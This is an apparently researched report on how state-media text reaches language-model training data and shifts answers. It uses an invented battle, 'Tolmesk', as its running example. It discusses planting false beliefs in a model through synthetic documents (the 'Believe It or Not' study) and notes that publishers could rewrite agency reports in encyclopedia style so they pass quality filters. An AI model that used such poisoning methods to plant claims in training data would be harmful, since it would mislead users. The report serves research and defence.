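The articles in this test were unusually popular, so they probably had more copies than an article about Tolmesk would. For any article, the number of copies that contain an error depends partly on how long the error stood. Few websites would have copied the casualty claim if an editor corrected it within a day, but if it stood for five years, most of the copies in a crawl could contain it. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies, which helps only if the website had updated its text, because a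 page crawled in 2024 can still contain an article from 2019.

According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), full retraining is the only remedy once harmful content is in a model's weights. This is probably too strong, since further training in the Meta experiment greatly changed what an existing model could recall. But a developer would first have to know which claims to correct. Searching the cleaned Wikipedia text for the Karvanian agency's name would not find the Tolmesk sentence, because the name was in the footnote.

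## How corpus filters treat state outlets

The Tolmesk footnote disappears when a developer converts Wikipedia to plain text, but its link to the Karvanian agency's report may still affect what else goes into the corpus. Some developers have used the pages that Wikipedia cites as examples of good web pages, and web crawlers use links to find and rank sites. A citation could therefore help the agency's own pages enter training data directly.

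Many developers start from Common Crawl. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, 64 percent of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of it (cited in Burns, 2026, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*). A raw crawl contains a lot of spam, menus and shop pages, so developers use quality filters, which are rules or programs for choosing which crawled pages to keep in the corpus.

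### Pages that Wikipedia cites

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the filter that Meta used for its first LLaMA models. Meta took five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, which supplied 67 percent of the training text. It trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia uses as references from pages picked at random, then discarded every page that the classifier didn't put in the reference group.

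Their description is one sentence long and gives no cutoff. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, had to fill in the details when they rebuilt the dataset as an open corpus:

1. They extracted 38 million web addresses from a 2023 snapshot of English Wikipedia.
2. They downloaded 300,000 of those pages to serve as examples of references.
3. They trained a classifier on single words, using the open-source program fastText.
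4. They scored every crawled page from 0 to 1 and discarded those below 0.25.

This cutoff left about as much Common Crawl text as LLaMA had used, which seems to be why they chose it.

As *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (2021) explains, fastText learns a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists for all the words in a document, and applies a standard statistical method called logistic regression to the average. With only two groups, this amounts to giving each word a weight:

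z = b + (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n words on the page, and b is a constant. Words typical of Wikipedia's references have positive weights, and words typical of random pages have negative ones. The table applies the formula to three very short pages, with invented weights and b = −0.5.

| Page | Words and weights | Average | z | Score | Result |
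|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvanian agency report | army 1, retook 2, border 1, ministry 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Kept |
| Blog by a Tolmesk resident | my −2, neighbour −1, heard −1, shooting 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | Discarded |
| Online shop | buy −3, free −2, delivery −2, cart −3 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.05 | Discarded |

The formula uses only the words on the page, not the web address or whether Wikipedia cites that page. The agency's report passes because it is written like a news report, and the resident's blog fails even though the resident was there.

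The footnote therefore gives the agency's report no direct advantage. It only makes the report one of the 38 million pages that the developers could have picked as examples. The Jerusalem Post counted 17,557 links from English Wikipedia to Iranian state outlets. If Weber and colleagues had drawn their examples at random from a set with that many Iranian links, the expected number of Iranian pages would have been

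300,000 × 17,557 ÷ 38,000,000 ≈ 139,

or about 1 in 2,200. For the Pravda network's 133 links, the same calculation gives one page. Removing so few examples would hardly change the weights.

Wikipedia's citations of news in general probably help the Karvanian agency much more than citations of the agency itself. News makes up roughly 30 percent of all Wikipedia citations, so the classifier learns to give high scores to the vocabulary of news reports, and state news agencies use much the same vocabulary as independent ones. The Karvanian agency would benefit even if no Wikipedia article had ever cited it.

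Neither paper mentions removing deprecated or blacklisted sources from the examples. The editors' years of argument about which outlets to trust thus affected these filters only where editors had already deleted the links.

### Classifiers in newer corpora

Newer filters mostly learn from a language model's ratings instead of Wikipedia's references. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe classifier-based filtering as central to prominent datasets such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. In the "educational" version, a large model such as Llama 3 70B rates a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learns to imitate those ratings and then scores the whole crawl, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3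 or 4.

The older method hasn't disappeared completely. The second version of RedPajama includes the Wikipedia-reference score among 46 optional quality measures, and Together AI, which hosts the dataset's page, provides sample code for the 0.25 cutoff. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried both a classifier of this kind and others trained on Llama 2's ratings, but doesn't say which of them Meta used for the final training data.

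Newer classifiers don't use Wikipedia's references as training examples, but they still favour text that reads like Wikipedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl, and told a language model to rewrite them in the style of an encyclopedia without changing the information. The average score rose with all three classifiers they tested. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, it rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a cutoff of 3, between 5 and just over 7 percent of the rewritten pages passed a classifier that had rejected the original.

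The rewriting model may have made mistakes or improved some confusing pages, so the researchers describe their numbers as approximate. To check the ratings that such classifiers learn from, they also had three people rate each of 100 pages by the same written criteria as a language model. The human scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

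These results matter for state media because much state-approved text, such as Ruwiki's altered articles, already looks like an encyclopedia. A publisher could also use a language model to turn a news agency's reports into reference articles at little cost, and more of them would then pass the filters. The researchers didn't test either kind of text.

### Style, subject and reliability

The filters described so far assess how a page is written, but developers can also filter by subject. Meta used a classifier to sort its web data by type of information, then reduced categories that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. Educational classifiers also favor some subjects as a side effect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 26 subject categories and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave some clearly higher scores than others, with science among the highest.

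Neither approach can distinguish the Karvanian agency's report on Tolmesk from an independent agency's report on the same battle, because the subject and style are the same. To treat the reports differently, a developer would need a rating of the publisher, such as those from State Media Monitor or Wikipedia's editors.

The published descriptions of the web data for LLaMA, RedPajama and Llama 3 don't mention any such rating. Meta comes closest with Llama 3, removing websites with adult content or a lot of personal information, and domains it had ranked as harmful under "a variety of Meta safety standards". Meta doesn't list those standards, so they could cover some state outlets, but the description doesn't suggest that they assess the reliability of news.

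Rating every site on the web would be hard. *CrediBench* (2025) tested how well language models can estimate a site's credibility. The models' estimates were off by about 15 percent on average and by more than 70 percent in the worst case. Without web search, the models declined to rate between 20 and 40 percent of the sites, nearly always because they had too little information. With search, that share fell to about 5 percent.

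A model that lacks information about a site may also rate it based on its name. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 misidentified migrationcenter.co.uk as a site about immigration and visas and rated it incorrectly as a result. A model could make the same mistake with the Pravda network's crimea-news.com.

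Other evidence suggests that ordinary filtering changes the political content of a corpus less than one might expect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled four pretraining datasets whose developers had selected text in different ways. The positions expressed in the datasets were very similar on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad web collection behind Olmo 3, and by 1.66 to 1 in the more strictly filtered collection for a later training stage. This is only indirect evidence about state media, since a filter could let in twice as many state outlets without changing the balance between left and right.

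### Wikipedia links and crawl priority

A filter can keep a page only if a crawler has downloaded it. Common Crawl archives a sample of the web, and Burns, who works there, writes that it uses two measures of how well connected a site is to decide what to crawl. Common Crawl gives these formulas for them:

PageRank: PR(v) = sum of PR(u) / L(u) over all sites u that link to v

Harmonic centrality: H(v) = sum of 1 / d(v,u) over all other sites u

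L(u) is the number of links from site u, and d(v,u) is the number of steps between two sites. A site gets a high PageRank if important sites link to it, and a high harmonic centrality if many sites are only a few steps away. Burns says that sites with a higher harmonic centrality are crawled more often. Harmonic centrality is harder for spammers to manipulate.

A link from Wikipedia could raise both scores. Suppose 1,000 websites link to Wikipedia and are four steps away from the Karvanian agency's site. Together they add 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 to the agency's harmonic centrality. If a Wikipedia article then links to the agency, those websites are two steps away and add 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 instead. An outlet as widely linked as RT would gain much less, because most sites can already reach it in a few steps.

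Only Wikipedia's first link to an outlet would make this difference. Common Crawl's first map of the web's links reduced them to connections between whole sites (Common Crawl, 2017). On such a map, English Wikipedia's thousands of links to Iranian state outlets would become perhaps a few dozen connections. If editors removed 99 of 100 links to an outlet, its connection to Wikipedia would remain.

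It is doubtful, though, that Wikipedia's links count at all. Wikipedia's software marks external links as "nofollow", a tag meant to stop search engines from treating a link as a recommendation. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler currently honours the tag, so it shouldn't discover the agency's report through the Tolmesk footnote. It is less clear whether a nofollow link still counts towards a site's rank. The 2017 map included links of all types, and *Suggestion to build backlinks alongh with columnar index* (2022), a discussion on Common Crawl's mailing list, confirms that the published maps don't record tags, so an outsider can't tell which links were nofollow.

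Common Crawl also notes that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented in its monthly crawls, because the crawler obeys sites' restrictions and avoids overloading them. Wikipedia may therefore affect crawl priority, but the effect is probably small, and none of these sources measures it.

Website owners can do more to attract the crawler. The Pravda network's main English site has a sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to treat the site as more valuable. ISD found hundreds of outside websites linking to the network, which fits that explanation, but the site was also publishing far more by then.

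Even if all 40,000 pages were in the same monthly Common Crawl, which has about two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it.

### State media in FineWeb

Li and colleagues measured how much state media got through both the crawler and the filters. They matched pages in FineWeb against 1,183 web addresses of state outlets and grouped State Media Monitor's seven levels into two classes. Their "controlled" class combines state-controlled outlets with captured ones.

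In the English part of FineWeb, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, while state media's share of all pages fell. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages is the product of these two shares, so the rise in the first does not by itself show that controlled outlets make up more of the corpus.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
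| Controlled outlets as a share of state media | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Other state media as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets gained only about 0.04 percentage points, growing from roughly 300,000 pages in the first crawl to 350,000 in the last. Independent public media almost disappeared, falling from about 470,000 pages to 21,000.

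Comparing only the end points also misses a peak in early 2017, when state media made up about 0.6 percent of pages. Controlled outlets accounted for nearly two-thirds of that, or almost 0.4 percent of the corpus. By 2025, their share of the corpus had fallen by more than half.

The controlled share first jumped sharply in 2016, from 36 to 60 percent between two successive crawls. Li and colleagues attribute this to an increase in controlled outlets' pages, which more than doubled while independent outlets' pages held steady. A change in what Common Crawl collected is a likelier explanation, since news organisations don't double their output within weeks. The researchers warn that such changes can affect the trends.

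For the later rise, they point to publishers who opted out of crawling. A site can do this with two lines in a file called robots.txt:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, stops visiting a site whose robots.txt file blocks it. The researchers infer that independent outlets blocked CCBot because those outlets' page counts fell several-fold while controlled outlets' counts changed far less. They don't report checking the outlets' robots.txt files. Their summary dates the sharp climb in controlled outlets' share to late 2024, but it came a little earlier, since their own figures already put that share at about 80 percent in May of that year.

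This explanation is plausible, and it means the filters didn't cause the change. Many publishers object to AI companies using their work for free. A government that pays for an outlet to reach foreign audiences has less reason to object. If independent outlets keep blocking crawlers and state-controlled ones don't, the state-controlled outlets' share will stay high even if every government publishes only as much as before.

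Blocking doesn't remove the pages that Common Crawl has already archived. FineWeb combines crawls from 2013 onwards, so a developer who uses all of it still gets many older pages from public broadcasters. The 93 percent figure describes only the newest crawls and matters most for recent events, which older crawls can't cover. For a battle in 2025, the corpus may include the state agency's report but not the BBC's.

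The audit's results also depend on the date of the ratings. With the 2022 ratings instead of the 2025 ones, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent. Controlled outlets' share of all pages would then have risen from about 0.12 to 0.16 percent, so the increase is small either way.

State media's share of a corpus doesn't show how often each article is repeated. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on the more thoroughly deduplicated version had done worse. The English part of the audit covers 79 million state media articles, but only 21 million remained when Li and colleagues kept just the latest copy from each web address, so the average article appears almost four times. Other web pages recur too, so this doesn't necessarily increase state media's share, but it gives a model more chances to memorise an article.

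Li and colleagues counted pages in FineWeb only after filtering, so their audit doesn't show whether the filters raise or lower state outlets' share. Finding that out would require the same count in the raw crawl for comparison. An educational filter like FineWeb-Edu's would change the shares again.

Because they matched addresses, their counts also miss state text on other sites, such as the copies that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX.

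### Shares in other languages

A share of 0.18 percent is probably too small to matter for most English questions, but in languages with less text on the web, a few outlets can make up a much larger part of the corpus. The table gives figures from FineWeb-2, the version of FineWeb for languages other than English, whose data runs to mid-2024. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
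|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Tibetan | 4.4% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.15% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

In Uyghur, at least one page in ten comes from a controlled outlet. The true figure may be higher because about 41 percent of the Uyghur state media pages are unrated. Most of the remaining Belarusian pages are also unrated.

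These percentages don't show which government is responsible. The researchers report them by language, not by outlet, and count American-funded broadcasters as controlled. Some of these broadcasters publish in the languages of countries whose governments they criticise, so the controlled pages in Uyghur or Belarusian could come from outlets with opposite accounts of the same events.

In Norwegian Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic, all the state media pages come from independent public broadcasters, so a high share of state media doesn't always mean state control. Without these pages, developers would have even less text in these languages.

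In a language with little text online, state media can make up a large share of a corpus with relatively few pages. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 pages in Uyghur, and about 30,000 of them, or about 18 percent, are from state media. In Russian, state media supply about seven million pages, but only 1 percent of the total.

Something similar can happen with a single topic in a large language. Researchers call a topic a data void when it has so few independent sources that whoever publishes on it dominates the results. English has plenty of text, but the only English text about Tolmesk is the agency's report and its copies. Li and colleagues suggest that news pages would be a better basis for comparison than all pages, but don't calculate that share.

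### What Llama 3.1 could reproduce

A page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it. In April 2026, DFRLab tested this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Meta had not yet trained this version to hold a conversation. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If the continuation matches the real article for several paragraphs, the model has almost certainly trained on that text.

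| Text | In Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Press release by CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War | Archived; number of copies not given | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Articles from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |

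The first two results are strong evidence that text from state outlets got through Meta's filters, because the model couldn't have produced the details of an obscure press release by chance. But they are individual cases, and DFRLab doesn't say how many articles it tried, so they don't show how often this happens. The test also shows only that the model had memorised the RT article. DFRLab didn't report asking it whether the biolabs existed.

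DFRLab thinks the model could reproduce the RT article because Common Crawl had archived it so often, but Meta's description of its data makes this less certain. Meta kept only the most recent version of the page at each web address and then removed near-copies across the whole dataset, which should have reduced 17 copies from one address to a single document. The text may instead have reached the model through other websites, on pages different enough to avoid removal. Meta also doesn't say that its web data came from Common Crawl.

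Copies on other websites are an even more likely explanation for the press release, because it went out through PR Newswire, a large distributor that sends releases to many websites at once. If the text came from one of those copies, a filter that blocked every CGTN address would have missed it.

The negative result is harder to interpret, because a model can train on a page without being able to reproduce it, especially if the page appeared only once in the training data. Meta's filters may have removed Reliable Russian News, or the training data may have contained too few copies of its articles for the model to memorise them. DFRLab correctly concludes that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it.

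The same test can't yet show much about the Pravda network, because Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it had no newer base model that was large and open enough to test this.

DFRLab also looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Common Crawl visited many of their websites but archived no article text in the pages that DFRLab checked. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so the articles were left out before any filter could assess them.

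## What state media in training data does to answers

Llama 3.1 can reproduce an RT article, but that doesn't show that state media change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues looked for this effect in six studies, the first five about China and the sixth comparing 37 other countries.

### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

The first study measured how much of the Chinese text in CulturaX overlaps with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. One collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

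They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two documents shared, using a score called cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is

similarity = s / √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. A news article with 100 sequences and a web page with 400 that have 40 in common score 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6 percent of them and the other in 94.8 percent.

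Of the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64 percent) matched. The rate was similar for pages about football or the weather, but higher for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, the rate was highest, at 24 percent, for pages about plenary sessions of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

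Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with state articles and were not reprints. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think the main reason for the matches is that standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. The 1.64 percent figure therefore measures how widely official wording has spread, but not how it affects a model.

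### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its continuation closely matched the last ten. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, and did no better on the others.

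The published examples of ordinary phrases are mostly standard notices, such as a website's statement that it doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. In a sample of CulturaX, the openings of the ordinary phrases occurred a median of 3,469 times, compared with 89 for those of the state phrases. The ordinary openings also had fewer possible endings, which should have made them easier to complete. The models still did at least as well on the state phrases, which is good evidence that official wording was common in their training data.

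A model's ability to complete these phrases is weaker evidence of where its training data got them. Many are slogans about "Xi Jinping Thought", which a university or company might also put on its website. The researchers partly answered this objection by getting models to reproduce some three-sentence passages from scripted articles. But a model that can finish a slogan won't necessarily give answers about Chinese politics that agree with it.

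### Training a model on scripted news

Only the third study changed a model's training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained three copies of it further, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
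- random CulturaX pages of similar length that didn't match the state collections

They saved each copy after every 6,400 training passages of up to 512 tokens each. The saved versions and the original model then got the same short training in following English instructions. For each of 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, GPT-4o compared their answers and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

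After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If the training had no effect, the figure would be around 50 percent. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The table summarises answers to two of the questions after 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
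|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Random web pages | Yes | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The two kinds of news covered similar topics in similar years, so the difference between them probably comes from how the government's scripts presented events. The random pages also had an effect, which means some of the change came from Chinese web text in general.

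The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and there was a smaller effect in English. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. When they translated the instruction training into Chinese, the effect shrank, so later training can offset some of what a model learns from state text.

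The 80 percent figure does not estimate the effect on ChatGPT. In the experiment, the model received thousands of scripted passages in a row near the end of its training, when text has the most influence. In a commercial corpus, the same passages would be scattered among billions of other pages. The figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so one kinder adjective counts the same as a complete reversal.

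### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned official wording from Chinese text, they should use more of it when a question is in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages. They translated the answers to hide which language the question had been in, and nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

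The researchers then asked four models a larger set of 828 questions and used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to judge the answers. The table shows how often the answer to the Chinese version of a question was more favourable to China.

| Developer | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 88.2% |

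Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. This makes it unlikely that the models' answers are simply more favorable to every government in Chinese.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites. The results were similar. Such questions are a small part of chatbot use, though. The researchers' sample implies that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in the collection were about Chinese politics, and in nearly half of those the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

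A gap between languages can have causes other than state media. Chinese websites may praise the government because censors delete criticism, or because many of their authors agree with it. Developers may also have trained their models more carefully in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six together.

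### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, the researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Most text in Turkmen, for example, is likely to come from people living under Turkmenistan's media laws. They asked the same four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language.

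Questions in the national language tended to produce more favourable answers in countries that Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, had scored low. In the countries with the freest media, answers differed little between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States, so a language like Turkmen doesn't produce flattering answers about every country.

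This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from other countries in many ways. For example, some of their languages have very little text online, and models may handle them less well. The researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of what state media publish from that of what censors suppress. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* mentions the second effect, in which less criticism reaches the training data if a government bans it in the local press. The distinction matters for Wikipedia because its editors can cite foreign newspapers on subjects that local ones have to avoid.

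### Tests on newer models

Waight and colleagues collected the commercial models' answers between late 2023 and early 2025, and the companies have since more or less retired those models. For the companion website, the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models available in the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

According to *Model Audit*, the language gap persisted in the repeat of the fourth study, where all nine models were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, and the researchers left out questions that a model had refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results cover a narrower set.

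DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, had only a small gap between languages. Its Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one about 59 percent of the time, because its English answers already praised the Chinese system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A developer could close the gap between languages by making the English answers as favourable as the Chinese ones. DeepSeek's results are also poor evidence about training data, because its developer has to comply with Chinese regulations.

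*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the memorised phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. This time the researchers accepted a match anywhere in the reply and let the new models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also told the new models, but not the old ones, to continue the text without comment.

*Cross-National Audit* shows that the relationship with press freedom also held. Its charts show 38 countries because they include China for reference. The website doesn't include a new version of the training experiment, so the evidence of cause and effect still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

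### How much could come through an encyclopedia

Figures from the first study allow a rough comparison of the direct and encyclopedia routes for Chinese.

Waight and colleagues got their ratio of 41 to 1 between official wording and Chinese Wikipedia by dividing 1.64 percent, the share of documents from any website that contain official wording, by 0.04 percent, the share that come from Wikipedia's own address. When they searched all websites for Wikipedia's wording, they found it in 0.13 percent of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1. This comparison is fairer because it includes copies of Wikipedia on other sites.

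Upsampling would reduce the ratio further. Suppose that a developer shows the model Chinese Wikipedia five times, more often than GPT-3's developers did, and that 5 percent of the encyclopedia's text is based on state outlets. The 5 percent is an invented figure, since nobody seems to have measured the real share.

| | Counting Wikipedia's own pages | Counting Wikipedia's wording anywhere |
|---|---|---|
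| Share of documents | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Effective share after five passes | 0.20% | 0.65% |
| Part that rests on state outlets | 0.010% | 0.033% |
| Official wording compared with that part | 164 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

The right-hand column overstates the encyclopedia route, because a developer who repeats Wikipedia doesn't also repeat the copies on other websites. Even with that overstatement, a Chinese model would be trained on official wording directly about 50 times as often as on claims that came through Wikipedia. The direct route almost certainly has more influence on the general tone of its answers about the Chinese government.

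Baidu's online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, may matter more than Wikipedia in this case. Documents from Baidu are about two and a half times as common in CulturaX as those from Chinese Wikipedia, although they also include Baidu's other services. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes Baidu Baike as heavily censored, while Chinese Wikipedia is blocked in China but uncensored.

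The ratio can't be carried over directly to English. Chinese newspapers have to print the government's scripts, which puts the same wording in many places, but Chinese state outlets have much less control over what English-language papers print. Li and colleagues found 2.35 million pages from Chinese state outlets in the English part of FineWeb, across twelve years of crawls. English Wikipedia has roughly 6.5 million articles, nearly three times as many, even before upsampling. Most of those articles have nothing to do with China, and only a small part of their text relies on any state outlet. Still, English Wikipedia is large relative to one government's outlets, which is the reverse of the situation in Chinese.

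Averages over a whole corpus are even less useful for a single obscure fact. Suppose a corpus contains the Karvanian agency's report on Tolmesk and three reprints. It also contains the Wikipedia article, which the developer uses three times, 20 copies of the article from other websites, and four sets of questions and answers that a language model wrote from it. The claim would appear in training 4 times by the direct route and 27 times by the encyclopedia route. With different numbers, the direct route could supply more of the repetitions, but the 1.64 percent has no bearing on which route supplies more.

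The six studies also measured how favourable answers were, whereas the claim about Tolmesk concerns what happened there. A model could repeat that no civilians died in Tolmesk without being more favourable to the Karvanian government in general. One of the study's supplements, on vaccine schedules in over 59 countries, comes closer to a factual question of this kind. The researchers say it strongly suggests that institutions other than state media can also influence models, but it doesn't cover encyclopedias either.

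### Does the apparent source matter in training?

The Tolmesk sentence might influence a model more in an encyclopedia's voice than in a news agency's, even if both versions appeared equally often in the training data. A few experiments have varied where a claim seems to come from.

One experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots from two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. Other training examples described some of the chatbots without naming a source, and these agreed with TechNews more often than with BusinessNews. When asked about a chatbot, the models tended to give TechNews's version, having learned from the training data alone which source was more reliable.

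*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reported a related effect. If large models also learn to trust real sources that seem more reliable, a claim that looks as if it comes from Wikipedia could influence their answers more than one with a state agency's dateline, because so much other text agrees with Wikipedia.

A more recent experiment suggests that the apparent source of a claim may not matter much. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

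The trained model repeated the claims, used them in related tasks, and usually defended them when another model argued against them for four turns. It gave up more easily on claims that contradicted basic science, such as one that stated a different law of gravity. Claims about recent events were easier to implant, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The Tolmesk claim is of this kind, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it.

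Slocum and colleagues found that varying how credible the documents' sources appeared made little difference. Everyday language made the model believe a claim somewhat less. The variety of the documents mattered much more. Training on many kinds of text worked better than training on paraphrases of a single description.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In the TechNews experiment the sources contradicted each other, so it was useful for the model to learn which one to follow. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim. If that explains the difference, Wikipedia's reputation would matter most for disputed claims. For a battle that only one agency reported, Wikipedia would matter mainly through the number of copies and rewritten versions it leads to. But 40,000 documents is far more than the few dozen that might mention Tolmesk, and source or style could have a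 different effect at that smaller scale.

Yang and Roberts's 2021 experiment comes closest to testing how encyclopedias affect language models. It compared models trained on Baidu Baike with models trained on Chinese Wikipedia. But the two encyclopedias differ in who writes them, what they cover and what censors have removed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding a state outlet's claim to an otherwise independent article.

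### An experiment on encyclopedia sentences

None of these experiments used encyclopedia sentences that rest on state outlets. A researcher could test such sentences by inventing 1,000 small events like the one at Tolmesk and assigning them at random to five groups of 200. The training corpus would describe the events in each group differently:

- a state agency's report with a dateline
- an encyclopedia sentence that names no source
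- the same sentence with "According to the Karvanian state agency"
- a blog post by a local resident
- no description at all, to show how often the model guesses correctly

Every description would make the same claim about its event, and the researcher would scatter the texts through an ordinary corpus so that the model didn't see them all at the end. After training, the researcher would ask about each event and count how often the model stated the claim as fact. If it did so for about half the events in a group, the standard error of that group's rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 5 points, so the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Repeating it with one, ten and a hundred copies of each text would show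 whether the style matters more for rare claims. Adding independent reports that contradict some claims would show whether the style matters more for disputed ones.

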